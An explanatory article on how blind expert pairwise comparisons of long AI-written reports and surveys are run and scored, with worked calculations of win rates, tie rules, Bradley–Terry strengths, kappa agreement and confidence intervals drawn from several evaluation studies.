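# Blind expert comparison of long AI-written documents: how it is done, how reliable it is and what it costs

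## How a blind expert comparison works

Blind expert comparison is a way to judge the quality of long AI-written documents, such as research reports, literature reviews and professional work products. Specialists read two or three documents on the same task, without knowing which system or person produced each one, and decide which is best. Evaluators then combine many of these verdicts into a score for each system. Psychologists have used the basic technique, paired comparison, to measure preferences since 1927, when L. L. Thurstone gave it a mathematical basis.

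Evaluators use the method because a long report has no answer key. *Deep Academic Survey* (Xu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared nine systems on writing academic surveys, which are articles that organise the research literature on a topic. The systems' average lengths ranged from 14 to 112 pages. Checking such a document claim by claim is rarely practical, because one report may hold hundreds of claims and a single claim can take hours to verify, as *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) notes. In the same study, PhD-level experts labelled claims from reports in their own fields. The researchers had mixed in some claims whose status they already knew, most of them real sentences with an error inserted, and the experts labelled 60.8% of these correctly. When the experts instead reviewed disputes between the existing label and an AI checker, with the evidence for each side, their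 accuracy rose over four rounds to 90.9%. This suggests that comparing two candidates is easier than judging one on its own, though the study tested single claims and does not show that experts choose well between whole reports.

Readers without the right background do worse still. In *LongEval* (2023), a study of how people evaluate long summaries, crowdworkers scored 62% at spotting planted errors, where guessing would give about 50%. Freelancers with professional writing experience scored 90%. Subject knowledge also changes what readers look for. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) examined written justifications from people who had chosen between two answers, 50 from experts and 50 from crowdworkers. The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 and the crowdworkers in 20, while the crowdworkers more often based their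 choice on conciseness. The two groups had judged different questions, which weakens the contrast somewhat.

### The procedure in order

The evaluators first choose a set of tasks and give every system the same ones. Xu, Xue and colleagues used 30 survey topics. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company OpenAI, had experts compare work on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. The results may not hold for other kinds of tasks, since a system that wins on computer science surveys may not win on legal memos.

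Next they collect a document from each system for each task. Some also add a human baseline, a document that a person wrote for the same task, as another entry in the comparison. A system's output varies from run to run, so Patwardhan and colleagues generated three documents per task from each model.

The next step is blinding, which means hiding from the judge which system or person produced each document. Xu, Xue and colleagues removed system names and file identifiers from the complete PDFs and labelled the documents A, B and C. They changed which system got which letter from topic to topic. If one system were always A, a judge who had come to like A would carry that preference into the next topic. They also stored the key to the letters separately and shuffled the order of the topics. The judges saw no automatic scores until they had handed in their decisions. These steps don't change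 the style of the text, which can still reveal which system wrote it.

Each judge works from a written protocol. The one that Xu, Xue and colleagues wrote names four things to weigh together:

- whether the literature supports the important claims
- whether the organisation covers the topic coherently
- whether the text analyses papers or merely lists them
- whether the manuscript is complete and readable

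It allows a tie only when the judge sees no meaningful difference in overall quality. It also tells judges not to guess at identities, consult one another or compare documents across topics.

The judge then gives an overall preference, a single judgement of which document is better as a whole. Many evaluators also collect criterion-by-criterion judgements, which are separate verdicts on named qualities, but they disagree about whether these should come before or after the overall preference. The form in *DeepSurvey* (2026) has experts write A, B or Tie for core quality, writing quality and content depth, and then give an overall judgement that combines the three. Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, used the reverse order in a study of synthetic speech. Their listeners chose an overall winner, and the software locked that choice before showing questions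 about six separate qualities. This was meant to stop listeners from adjusting either judgement to fit the other. For documents, asking about the criteria first has an advantage, because a judge who must think about depth before choosing is less likely to choose on polish. The drawback is that it also steers the judge towards the qualities listed on the form.

Some evaluators also ask the experts to explain their choices in writing. Patwardhan and colleagues required detailed justifications and later grouped them to find out why documents lost, for instance because they didn't follow instructions or were badly formatted.

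Finally, the evaluators reveal the source of each document and combine the verdicts. If several judges ranked the same set, the evaluators may take the majority verdict on each pair or count every judge's verdict separately. The two methods can give different percentages from the same rankings, so readers need to know which one produced a published figure.

### Who counts as an expert

Studies differ in whom they count as an expert. Patwardhan and colleagues required at least four years of experience in the occupation, and their experts averaged fourteen. Candidates also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. *InsightRAG* (2026), another study of survey-writing systems, used PhD students with expertise related to the topics. Xu, Song and colleagues asked for a bachelor's degree in the field and some work experience in it.

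A comparison can also use judges who are experts in the type of document rather than its subject. Xu, Xue and colleagues recruited two senior doctoral researchers and one research scientist, all with a background in AI and in assessing surveys. They judged all 30 topics, including nine outside computer science, and did not have to verify every technical claim. Such judges can tell whether a survey makes an argument or only lists papers, but they are less able to notice when it omits the most important paper in a field they don't know.

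*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes near-experts from deep-experts. Near-experts judged reports on questions they had picked as within or close to their own specialty, while deep-experts judged reports on questions they had written themselves, on topics they knew intimately. Only deep-experts can be expected to know in advance what a good answer must contain.

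Evaluators need to be independent as well as knowledgeable. The three evaluators in the survey study had not helped build the system, and none belonged to its developers' laboratory.

### Pairs, triads and ratings

In a pairwise comparison, the judge says which of two documents is better, with or without the option of a tie. In a triadic comparison, the judge ranks three documents on the same task. Ranking three documents gives a result for all three possible pairs, while comparing each pair separately would take six readings instead of three. But the results from a triad are not independent, because a judge who misreads one document and ranks it last makes it lose two comparisons.

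A judge can instead rate each document on a fixed scale. In *SurveyWeave* (2026), three AI researchers rated that system's surveys one at a time for usefulness, from 1 to 5, and none of the 25 ratings fell below 3. Because the raters had no other document beside each survey, it is hard to tell whether the surveys were good or the raters were lenient. The raters were also co-authors who knew the source, and they present the result only as a check on usefulness.

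Even with blinding, scores depend on how strictly each judge grades. One judge may give two reports a 4 and a 5 where another gives them a 2 and a 3, though both prefer the same report. Asking judges only which report is better removes this difference in strictness. Hwang and colleagues add that judges then don't need to apply an exact definition of each criterion. However, a comparison doesn't show whether either report is good, because the better of two bad reports still wins. Anand and colleagues recovered part of that information by replacing the plain tie option with "Both Good" and "Both Bad".

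### From rankings to win rates

A system's win rate is the share of its pairwise comparisons that it wins, under a stated rule for ties. Suppose one expert ranks three reports A over B over C. That ranking implies three pairwise results:

| Pair | Winner |
|---|---|
| A and B | A |
| A and C | A |
| B and C | B |

A has won two comparisons out of two, B one out of two, and C none. Each system's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins across all tasks and judges.

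The rule for ties can change a win rate considerably. A system with four wins, two ties and four losses has a win rate of 40% if only outright wins count, 50% if a tie counts as half a win, and 60% if a tie counts as a full win. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which measures the economic value of AI output, uses the last rule and calls the result a win-tie rate. This is a sensible measure of how often an AI document is at least as good as a human one, but it should not be compared with a win rate that leaves ties out.

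Win rates are enough when every system has met every other on the same tasks. They mislead when some systems have faced weaker opponents. In the speech study, one system supported two languages and another ten, so they had not faced the same field. For such cases evaluators use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns many pairwise results into one strength score per system. If s_i is the strength of system i, then

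P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

Suppose A beats B in three comparisons out of four, and B beats C in two out of three. Strengths of 6 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit both results, since 6/(6 + 2) = 3/4 and 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3. No expert has compared A with C, but the formula predicts that A would win 6/(6 + 1) of the time, or about 86%.

Real results seldom match any set of strengths exactly, so a computer searches for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) describes the standard method, which Ernst Zermelo published in 1929. It starts from any convenient strengths, often random ones. To update a system's strength, it divides the number of comparisons with each opponent by the sum of the two current strengths, adds up the results, and divides the system's number of wins by that total. It repeats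 these updates for all the systems until the strengths settle. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so the scale is arbitrary. On Newman's scale, a strength is the odds of beating an average competitor, so a system with strength 3 would beat an average competitor three times in four.

The fit fails if one system has won every comparison, because its estimated strength then grows without limit. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) states the general condition that, however the systems are divided into two groups, some member of each group must have beaten some member of the other. A small expert study can easily fail to meet this condition. Newman's remedy is to add a mild assumption that extreme strengths are unlikely. The model also gives each system a single number, so it cannot represent a case where A usually beats B, B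 usually beats C and C usually beats A.

### Measuring agreement

A win rate is more trustworthy if a second expert would have given the same verdicts. Inter-rater agreement is how often two judges of the same comparisons agree, expressed most simply as a percentage. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an invented example in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal and agree on 17, or 85%.

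Some of that agreement would arise by luck. Kappa corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. In the example, one obstetrician calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%. If each assigned labels at random at those rates, both would say "abnormal" for 0.30 × 0.45 of the traces and "normal" for 0.70 × 0.55, so they would agree on 0.52 of the traces. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69. Researchers commonly call values between about 0.6 and 0.8 substantial agreement, though that is only a convention.

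For the same rate of agreement, kappa is lower when one verdict dominates. Suppose two judges compare systems X and Y on 20 tasks, and the first prefers X on 18 and the second on 17. If they agree on 17 tasks, their agreement rate is 85%, but two judges who favour X this often would agree on 78% by chance, so kappa is only 0.32. Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations*, had two annotators check AI summaries of medical reviews. The annotators agreed 87% of the time on fluency, with a kappa of 0.52, and 77% of the time on whether the summary named the right treatment, with a kappa of 0.60. Kappa was lower for fluency probably because most of the summaries were fluent. When one system wins nearly everything, a low kappa is weak evidence that the judges were careless, so it helps to have both the agreement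 rate and kappa.

If one judge declares a tie and the other picks a winner, a strict rule counts it as a disagreement, but Patwardhan and colleagues give half credit. They score a win for the AI document as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and define agreement as 1 minus the absolute difference between the two judges' scores. For example, if the judges give the same verdict in five of ten comparisons, only one of them declares a tie in four, and they pick opposite winners in one, agreement is 50% under the strict rule and 70% with half credit.

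With three or more judges, researchers must also choose how to count agreement. Vanbelle and colleagues list three ways: count the cases where all judges agree, count the cases where a majority agrees, or average the agreement over all pairs of judges. Averaging over pairs is the most common. It is also the basis of Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa that most studies with three or more judges report. The majority rule is of little use when three judges choose between two options, because at least two of them must agree.

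### Automatic judges

Expert reading is slow, so many evaluators would like to replace it with an automatic judge, a language model or formula that scores or compares documents. An older example is ROUGE, which counts the word sequences a text shares with a human-written reference. Wang and colleagues found that rankings of systems by ROUGE and similar measures were unrelated or even negatively related to the human rankings.

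Most newer automatic judges are language models, and the blind procedure changes little for them. In *Joules-to-GDP*, a model received the task, a marking guide, the source files and two unlabelled documents, one from an AI system and one from a human expert. The researchers balanced which document came first.

Researchers usually test an automatic judge by measuring how often it agrees with experts, because without an answer key, expert verdicts are the closest available standard. Hwang and colleagues found 17 benchmarks for research-writing systems and list 12 that use human scores in this way. The judge's agreement with experts is then compared with how often experts agree with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues' automatic judge agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points below the 71% agreement between experts.

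Agreement between experts and an automatic judge can be measured at the item level, on one document or comparison at a time, or at the system level, on results averaged over all of a system's documents. Suppose experts prefer system X to system Y on 60 tasks out of 100, and the judge also prefers X on 60. They agree perfectly at the system level, but if their verdicts were otherwise unrelated, they would match on only about 52 tasks. Such a judge might be adequate for ranking systems but would be of little use for deciding which of two particular reports to rely on.

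Agreement among automatic judges is weaker evidence. In *Joules-to-GDP*, any two of the three language models gave the same verdict 72% to 77% of the time. They were fairly consistent with one another, but an expert might still disagree with them, and they may share a weakness. A judge without domain knowledge can miss subtle errors and omissions, so in *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert-level reports, specialists write guidance for the automatic judge on each task. Human experts can also share weaknesses. Huang and colleagues point out that agreement figures cannot reveal a blind spot that the judges have in common. Two experts who overlook the same error will count as agreeing.

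## Three experts rank AI-written academic surveys

The appendix of *Deep Academic Survey* lists every ranking its three outside evaluators gave, so anyone can recalculate the published results and see how much they depend on the counting rules.

The evaluators compared surveys from three systems. DAS, built by Xu, Xue and colleagues, plans a taxonomy of the field, assigns papers to its sections, drafts the text and sends weak passages back for repair. Naive RAG writes directly from summaries of 300 papers, without planning or review. In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a language model writes from documents found by a search. AutoSurvey, an earlier public system, uses its own collection of 530,000 papers. All three ran on the same language model, Qwen3.5, so differences between their surveys come from the workflow and the source material.

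AutoSurvey's collection covers only computer science, so the evaluators ranked three manuscripts on each of the 21 computer-science topics and two on each of the other nine, for a total of 21 × 3 + 9 = 72 pairwise comparisons. An automatic judge also scored six other AI systems and a set of human-written surveys, but the evaluators saw none of these, so their rankings can't be used to compare DAS with a human author.

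The evaluators had to read the complete PDFs and give one overall ranking per topic. The protocol set no weights for literature support, organisation, analysis and completeness, so one evaluator could care most about citations and another about structure. Evaluators could not declare a tie merely because both manuscripts were acceptable, or change a ranking after seeing someone else's. The form didn't ask for reasons.

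### From 30 topics to 72 results

Four of the topics show how the conversion works. D stands for DAS, R for Naive RAG and A for AutoSurvey.

| Topic | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Memory in AI agents | D > R > A | D > A > R | D > A > R | D > A > R |
| 12. Continual learning | R > D > A | D > A > R | D > A > R | D > A > R |
| 15. Efficient model serving | D > R = A | D > A > R | D > A > R | D > A > R |
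| 18. Software supply-chain security | R > A > D | R > A > D | R = A > D | R > A > D |

On topic 12, Expert 1 ranked Naive RAG first, DAS second and AutoSurvey third. Experts 2 and 3 both ranked DAS first, AutoSurvey second and Naive RAG third. In pairwise votes, DAS therefore beats AutoSurvey 3–0 and Naive RAG 2–1, and AutoSurvey beats Naive RAG 2–1. Expert 1 differed from the others only in placing Naive RAG first instead of last, which split the vote in two of the three comparisons.

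The same steps for all 30 topics give these totals, with wins, ties and losses counted for the system named first:

| Pair | Majority verdicts | Individual votes |
|---|---|---|
| DAS and Naive RAG | 27–0–3 | 80–0–10 |
| DAS and AutoSurvey | 19–0–2 | 56–1–6 |
| AutoSurvey and Naive RAG | 15–0–6 | 41–5–17 |

All three experts put DAS last on two topics, software supply-chain security and causal representation learning. Something was probably visibly wrong with those two manuscripts, but without written reasons the developers can't tell from the rankings what it was.

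### What to do with ties

The rule for ties makes little difference to DAS, which had one tie in 153 votes. It matters more for AutoSurvey against Naive RAG:

| Rule for a tie | Calculation | AutoSurvey's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as a loss | 41 / 63 | 65% |
| Counts as half a win | 43.5 / 63 | 69% |
| Dropped | 41 / 58 | 71% |
| Counts as a win | 46 / 63 | 73% |

AutoSurvey leads under every rule for counting ties, but its win rate varies by eight percentage points depending on the rule. Researchers use different rules. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), a study of AI research agents, counts a tie as a win for neither side. Under that rule, AutoSurvey wins 65% of comparisons and Naive RAG wins 27%, with the other 8% tied. *CoArena* (2026), which compares AI agents that operate computers, counts a tie as half a win for each side and calls this the standard approximation.

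Dropping ties can make a close contest look more decisive than it was. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed chatbots. Among pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive votes, the median share of ties was 11.4%. It rose to 21.1% for pairs in which neither chatbot won more than 60% of the decisive votes. For a pair closer than nine in ten of the others, the winner's share was 13.3 percentage points above 50% when ties were dropped, but 10.5 points above when each tie counted as half a win for both chatbots. Counting ties this way also raised the number of votes needed to detect the lead reliably from 186 to 300.

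Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, doubt that a tie means the two systems are equally good. In 106,000 votes from the same website, the gap between two chatbots' overall ratings had almost no effect on the chance of a tie. The type of question mattered more. In a sample of 3,000 votes, ties were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. These findings may differ from Lee's because Lee measured how close two chatbots were by the votes between them, while Tang and colleagues used overall ratings.

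The survey experts declared six ties in 216 votes. Five were between AutoSurvey and Naive RAG, the closest pair, which fits Lee's finding. But each tie was on a different topic, so no two experts declared the same one. If two manuscripts had been equal in quality, a second expert would probably have hesitated over them too. Six cases are too few to be sure, but the ties look more like individual experts' uncertainty than equal quality, and it is reasonable to count that uncertainty as half a win.

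### Majority voting and cycles

A majority verdict is one that at least two of the three experts gave. Each expert could choose a win, a tie or a loss, so all three could have disagreed and left no majority, but this never happened. None of the six ties became a majority verdict, because the other two experts agreed on a winner each time.

A panel's majority verdict can be more reliable than a single member's. If each expert independently picks the better manuscript 80% of the time, the majority of three picks it about 90% of the time. The gain disappears if the experts make the same mistakes, for instance because length impresses all three too easily. Majority verdicts also don't show how close the vote was, since 2–1 counts the same as 3–0. Seven of the 21 majority verdicts on AutoSurvey and Naive RAG were 2–1.

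With three systems, majority verdicts can contradict one another. Suppose the experts rank the manuscripts like this:

| Expert | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A > B > C |
| 2 | B > C > A |
| 3 | C > A > B |

Majority verdicts can form a cycle even when each expert is consistent. For example, if experts 1 and 3 prefer manuscript A to B, experts 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and experts 2 and 3 prefer C to A, no manuscript comes first. Xu and colleagues checked for cycles and found none, so the majority verdicts on each topic could be combined into a single ranking.

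The absence of cycles is weak evidence that the experts agreed. Three people who ranked three manuscripts at random, without ties, would produce a cycle one time in 18, so over 21 topics they would produce no cycles about 30% of the time.

### How certain is 27 out of 30?

DAS won 90% of the majority verdicts against Naive RAG, but another 30 topics of the same kind might have given a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true win rate.

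The usual formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly here. With p = 0.9 and n = 30 it gives a range of 79% to 101%, and a win rate above 100% is impossible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated results. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

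(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 27 wins out of 30 it runs from 74% to 97%. DAS is clearly ahead, but its true win rate could be nearer three in four than nine in ten.

The result for second place is much less certain. AutoSurvey's 15 wins out of 21 give an interval from 50% to 86%. If the two systems were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time.

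The three experts gave the same verdict on 29 of the 30 topics, so their individual votes add little information about how DAS would do on new topics. Treating the 80 wins out of 90 votes as independent therefore gives an interval that is too narrow, from 81% to 94%. When several people judge the same comparison, *CoArena* avoids this problem by counting their consensus verdict as a single result.

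Even the wider interval leaves out some uncertainty. It is calculated as if the 30 topics were a random sample, but the researchers chose subjects with a large recent literature and several competing methods. It also doesn't account for the choice of these three experts, and a different panel might have had different preferences.

### Agreement, and which system comes first

All three experts gave the same verdict on 63 of the 72 comparisons, or 87.5%. In six of the other nine, one expert declared a tie while the other two picked the same winner. Experts picked opposite winners in only three. Expert 1 was the lone dissenter in six of the nine disagreements.

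Xu and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.726. *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) sets out the formula, which needs two quantities. The first is the average agreement between pairs of experts. In a unanimous comparison all three pairs of experts agree, and in a 2–1 split only one pair does:

(63 × 1 + 9 × 1/3) / 72 = 0.917

The second is the agreement expected by chance. The experts' 216 votes contain 177 wins, 6 ties and 33 losses for the system named first. Two people who voted at random in these proportions would agree with a probability of

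(177/216)² + (6/216)² + (33/216)² = 0.696

Kappa is then (0.917 − 0.696) / (1 − 0.696), which comes to 0.726 with unrounded figures.

The chance agreement figure depends on which system the researchers name first in each comparison, which is an arbitrary choice. A "win" is a win for the system named first, and they always named the stronger one first, putting DAS before both rivals and AutoSurvey before Naive RAG. That is why 82% of the votes are wins. If a coin toss decided the order in each comparison, the experts' opinions would be the same, but about half of the wins would become losses and about half of the losses would become wins. The expected totals would be 105 wins, 6 ties and 105 losses, chance agreement would fall to 0.473, and kappa would rise to about 0.84.

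Kappa is lower when one verdict dominates, and can even be negative. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of AI systems that extract legal issues from court judgments, two raters gave identical scores 78.6% of the time, but kappa was −0.11 because nearly all the scores fell in one category. In a pairwise comparison, researchers can change the balance between categories by swapping the names of the two items compared, which they can't do in most rating tasks because the categories have a fixed meaning.

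The 0.84 value is the better measure of whether another expert would choose the same manuscript. It assumes random order, which fits this study because the manuscripts carried letters that changed from topic to topic, so an evaluator who was guessing could not favour DAS. The published 0.726 is stricter. It excludes the agreement expected from a shared tendency to prefer DAS, so it mostly measures whether the experts agreed on the cases where DAS was not the better manuscript. It would be the more useful value if the evaluators could recognise DAS from its style.

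Another option is the AC1 coefficient, which estimates chance agreement differently from kappa. For these votes it is about 0.90 with the stronger system first and 0.89 in random order, so the order hardly matters. However, *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning by Vach and Gerke that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the model of chance. Researchers can avoid much of the confusion by publishing the raw votes, as Xu and colleagues did.

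The overall figures also combine easy and hard decisions. Calculated separately for each pair of systems, with the stronger one first, agreement looks like this:

| Pair | Unanimous | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS and Naive RAG | 29 of 30 | 98% | 0.89 |
| DAS and AutoSurvey | 20 of 21 | 97% | 0.84 |
| AutoSurvey and Naive RAG | 14 of 21 | 78% | 0.55 |

The experts agreed almost perfectly about DAS and much less about the other two systems. If the three systems had been closer in quality, agreement would probably have been nearer to the level in the bottom row.

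### What the experts knew and how much they read

The paper's main text calls the evaluators domain experts, but their background was in AI, not in each survey's subject. The nine topics outside the computer-science group include protein design, solid-state batteries and extreme weather. Most of the nine are about uses of machine learning, so the evaluators would have understood the methods better than the chemistry or biology.

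All three evaluators preferred DAS on all nine topics. DAS may have written better surveys. But readers who don't know a field may rely more on visible features such as a clear structure, a long reference list and good figures, which would also tend to make them agree. A battery chemist reading the same two manuscripts could have helped distinguish between these explanations.

Some factual mistakes would also have been hard to spot. DAS and Naive RAG both wrote from summaries that a language model had extracted from papers. AI models checked five aspects of each of 20 summaries and found unsupported statements in 7 of the 100 checks. One summary described a roughly 417-fold reduction in computing time as four orders of magnitude, or 10,000-fold. A reader would have to open the original paper to notice an error like this in a survey.

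The amount of reading makes such checks unlikely. The surveys averaged 47.2 pages for DAS, 13.7 for Naive RAG and 112.2 for AutoSurvey. Each evaluator therefore faced about

30 × 47.2 + 30 × 13.7 + 21 × 112.2 ≈ 4,200 pages

More than half of these pages came from AutoSurvey. At two minutes a page, the task would take 140 hours, or three and a half working weeks. The appendix gives no reading times, so it is unclear whether the evaluators read everything closely or skimmed the longer manuscripts. If they skimmed, the rankings mostly reflect structure and presentation, and length and figures may also have helped them recognise the systems. Recording the time spent on each manuscript would have taken almost no effort.

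### The automatic judges chose a different runner-up

Two language models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.6, also scored the surveys. They rated 16 criteria from 1 to 5, covering citations, organisation, argument and presentation, and the total score is the plain average. On the 21 computer-science topics, the results compare with the expert verdicts as follows:

| System | Expert comparisons won, by majority | Qwen3.5 score | Kimi K2.6 score |
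|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 37 of 42 | 4.32 | 4.04 |
| AutoSurvey | 17 of 42 | 3.73 | 3.11 |
| Naive RAG | 9 of 42 | 3.96 | 3.23 |

Both models ranked DAS first, Naive RAG second and AutoSurvey third. Xu and colleagues treat this agreement as support for their main ordering, but it supports only DAS's first place. The experts put AutoSurvey ahead of Naive RAG, by 15 topics to 6, so anyone relying on the models alone would have reversed the experts' second and third places, even though the two models agreed.

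The difference may come from how the criteria are weighted. Qwen3.5 gave AutoSurvey a higher average than Naive RAG for citations (3.81 against 3.67) but lower averages for organisation, argument and presentation. The experts were free to give more weight to AutoSurvey's much broader literature (544 references per survey against 89) than to its weaker structure. The length of a manuscript they hadn't read closely may also have misled them. Some of the gap could be chance, since there were only 21 topics.

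The two models agreed less on details than on the overall order. Across the 48 average scores, one for each system on each criterion, the correlation between the two models' scores was 0.507, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The scores differed by 0.63 points on average. Qwen3.5 gave AutoSurvey's page layout 5.00, while Kimi K2.6 gave it 2.29. *DeepSurvey* reports milder disagreement. Three judge models all put the DeepSurvey system first, but its lead over the strongest rival ranged from 0.19 to 0.73 points.

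On individual topics, the two models agreed on 48 of the 63 computer-science comparisons, or 76%. Pairs of experts agreed on an average of 90% of the same comparisons. On the other nine topics, the experts were unanimous every time but the models agreed on five, so at least one model must have disagreed with the experts on each of the remaining four. The paper does not report how often each model matched the experts on individual topics. A developer would need that figure before using either model to choose between two particular surveys.

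## Five annotators rank research reports from six systems

Hwang and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI, measured how often an automatic judge agrees with experts on individual comparisons, which the survey study did not. Their experts agreed with one another much less often than the survey evaluators did, partly because the two studies counted ties differently and compared different systems.

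The automatic judge belongs to ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of 200 computer-science questions from real users. An AI system answers each question with a report that cites research papers. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then scores the report on four criteria:

- answer recall, the share of the necessary points that the report covers
- answer relevance, the share of paragraphs that directly address the question
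- citation precision, the share of citations that support the claims they accompany
- citation recall, the share of claims that their citations fully support

The overall score is the plain average of the four.

To test these scores, the researchers hired five annotators through the freelance platform Upwork, at an average of $31 an hour. Four had PhDs and one had a master's degree. Four specialised in computer science, and one was a mathematician with experience annotating computer-science material. For each question, an annotator read reports from three of six systems and ranked them gold, silver or bronze by personal preference, with ties allowed. Each set of three took 45 to 50 minutes. Each set was ranked by two annotators, so the 200 questions produced 600 pairwise comparisons with two verdicts each.

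Two of the six systems, ScholarQA and a smaller model called ScholarQA-SFT, were the institute's own. The others were Elicit, OpenAI Deep Research, Perplexity and STORM.

### How much the annotators agreed

The two annotators gave the same verdict in 55.0% of the comparisons. Hwang and colleagues count it as a disagreement when one annotator declares a tie and the other picks a winner, and report that agreement rises to 82.9% if such cases earn half credit. Pairs of experts in the survey study agreed 92% of the time, but they seldom declared ties.

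The 82.9% figure can't be correct as described. If the annotators agreed exactly in 55.0% of comparisons, half credit for all the others would raise the total to only 77.5%. The published figure would fit if comparisons where one annotator declared a tie and the other picked a winner had earned full credit. Those would then make up 27.9% of comparisons, and the annotators would have picked opposite winners in the other 17.1%. Giving the tie cases half credit would lower the agreement figure to about 69%.

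If this reading is right, two annotators contradicted each other outright in about one comparison in six. More often, one saw a difference and the other didn't.

The paper gives no kappa for these verdicts, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose each annotator declares a tie with probability t and otherwise picks either report equally often. Chance agreement is then

t² + (1 − t)² / 2

For any t between 10% and 40%, this is between 33% and 42%, and kappa is roughly 0.2 to 0.3. The comparable value for the survey evaluators was 0.84.

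### Close systems produce more disagreement

Hwang and colleagues recalculated agreement for smaller groups of systems. They used the annotators' final ranking to choose some groups that were close in quality and some that were far apart:

| Systems compared | Agreement between annotators | Agreement of automatic judge with annotators |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA and Perplexity (first and last) | 73.1% | 83.7% |
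| ScholarQA, OpenAI and Perplexity | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| ScholarQA and ScholarQA-SFT (first and second) | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| ScholarQA, ScholarQA-SFT and OpenAI | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |

Equally careful annotators will agree less often when the systems are close in quality. Ignoring ties, suppose two annotators each independently prefer the stronger system's report with probability p. They agree when both prefer it or both prefer the other one, so the rate of agreement is p² + (1 − p)². They agree 82% of the time if the stronger system is much better and p is 0.9, but only 52% of the time if the systems are close and p is 0.6.

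The same formula explains how the automatic judge could agree with the annotators more often than they agreed with each other. Suppose the annotators preferred ScholarQA to Perplexity 83.7% of the time. A judge that always chose ScholarQA would match them 83.7% of the time, but two annotators would agree with each other in only 0.837² + 0.163², or 72.7%, of the comparisons, which is close to the published 73.1%. High agreement on such an unequal pair therefore doesn't show that the judge can identify the cases where the weaker system wrote the better report.

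The evidence from this study alone is weak. If the study compared all pairs of systems equally often, it compared each pair about 40 times, and the 18-point gap between 73.1% and 55.3% has a margin of error of about 20 points. The researchers also used the same verdicts to choose the groups and to measure agreement within them, which exaggerates the contrast somewhat.

A larger dataset supports the same conclusion. *ReFigBench* (2026), which compares how well AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, collected 2,990 human verdicts that named a winner. The automatic judge agreed with 46.7% of verdicts where its own scores for the two figures were less than two points apart, and with 87.0% where they were more than ten points apart.

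*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) deliberately used close pairs. It kept only the two best reports for each question, because pairs with an obvious winner are less useful for training a scoring model. When GPT-5 was asked which of the two reports was better, it agreed with the majority of experts 59.9% of the time. Scores from a fixed set of general criteria agreed with the majority 48.8% of the time, no better than chance.

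### The automatic judge does better on systems than on reports

Over all the questions, the annotators and the automatic judge ranked the six systems as follows:

| System | Annotators | Automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA | 1 | 1 |
| ScholarQA-SFT | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 3 | 5 |
| STORM | 4 | 4 |
| Elicit | 5 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 6 |

Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Six systems make 15 pairs, of which 11 are in the same order here and 4 are reversed, so tau is 7/15, or 0.47. Hwang and colleagues report 0.40, which they call a moderate correlation. The difference may be because they averaged over two sets of 100 questions.

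Three of the four reversed pairs involve Elicit, and removing it raises tau from 0.40 to 0.70. The researchers suspect that converting all the reports to a common format put Elicit at a disadvantage. That may be true, but removing the system on which the judge and the annotators disagree most will usually raise tau, so 0.40 is the safer figure. Even that is uncertain with only six systems, because a random ranking would match the annotators' ranking at least as well as the judge's did about 14% of the time.

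At the item level, tau was only 0.25. The judge's scores were almost never equal, so the researchers counted small differences as ties, setting the threshold so that ties were about as frequent as among the annotators' verdicts. The judge's verdict then matched an annotator's in 51.6% of comparisons, and in 62.4% of those where the two annotators agreed.

Changing the language model or its settings made little difference. With five alternatives, agreement ranged from 51.5% to 57.1% and system-level tau from 0.40 to 0.53.

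### Overall preference is a poor test of a single criterion

An automatic judge may score citations correctly even when its citation scores don't predict which report an expert prefers. If report A has better citations but report B covers the topic better, an expert who cares more about coverage will prefer B, and the judge's correct citation score will count as a mistake.

The researchers therefore added two smaller settings in which annotators judged the criteria as well:

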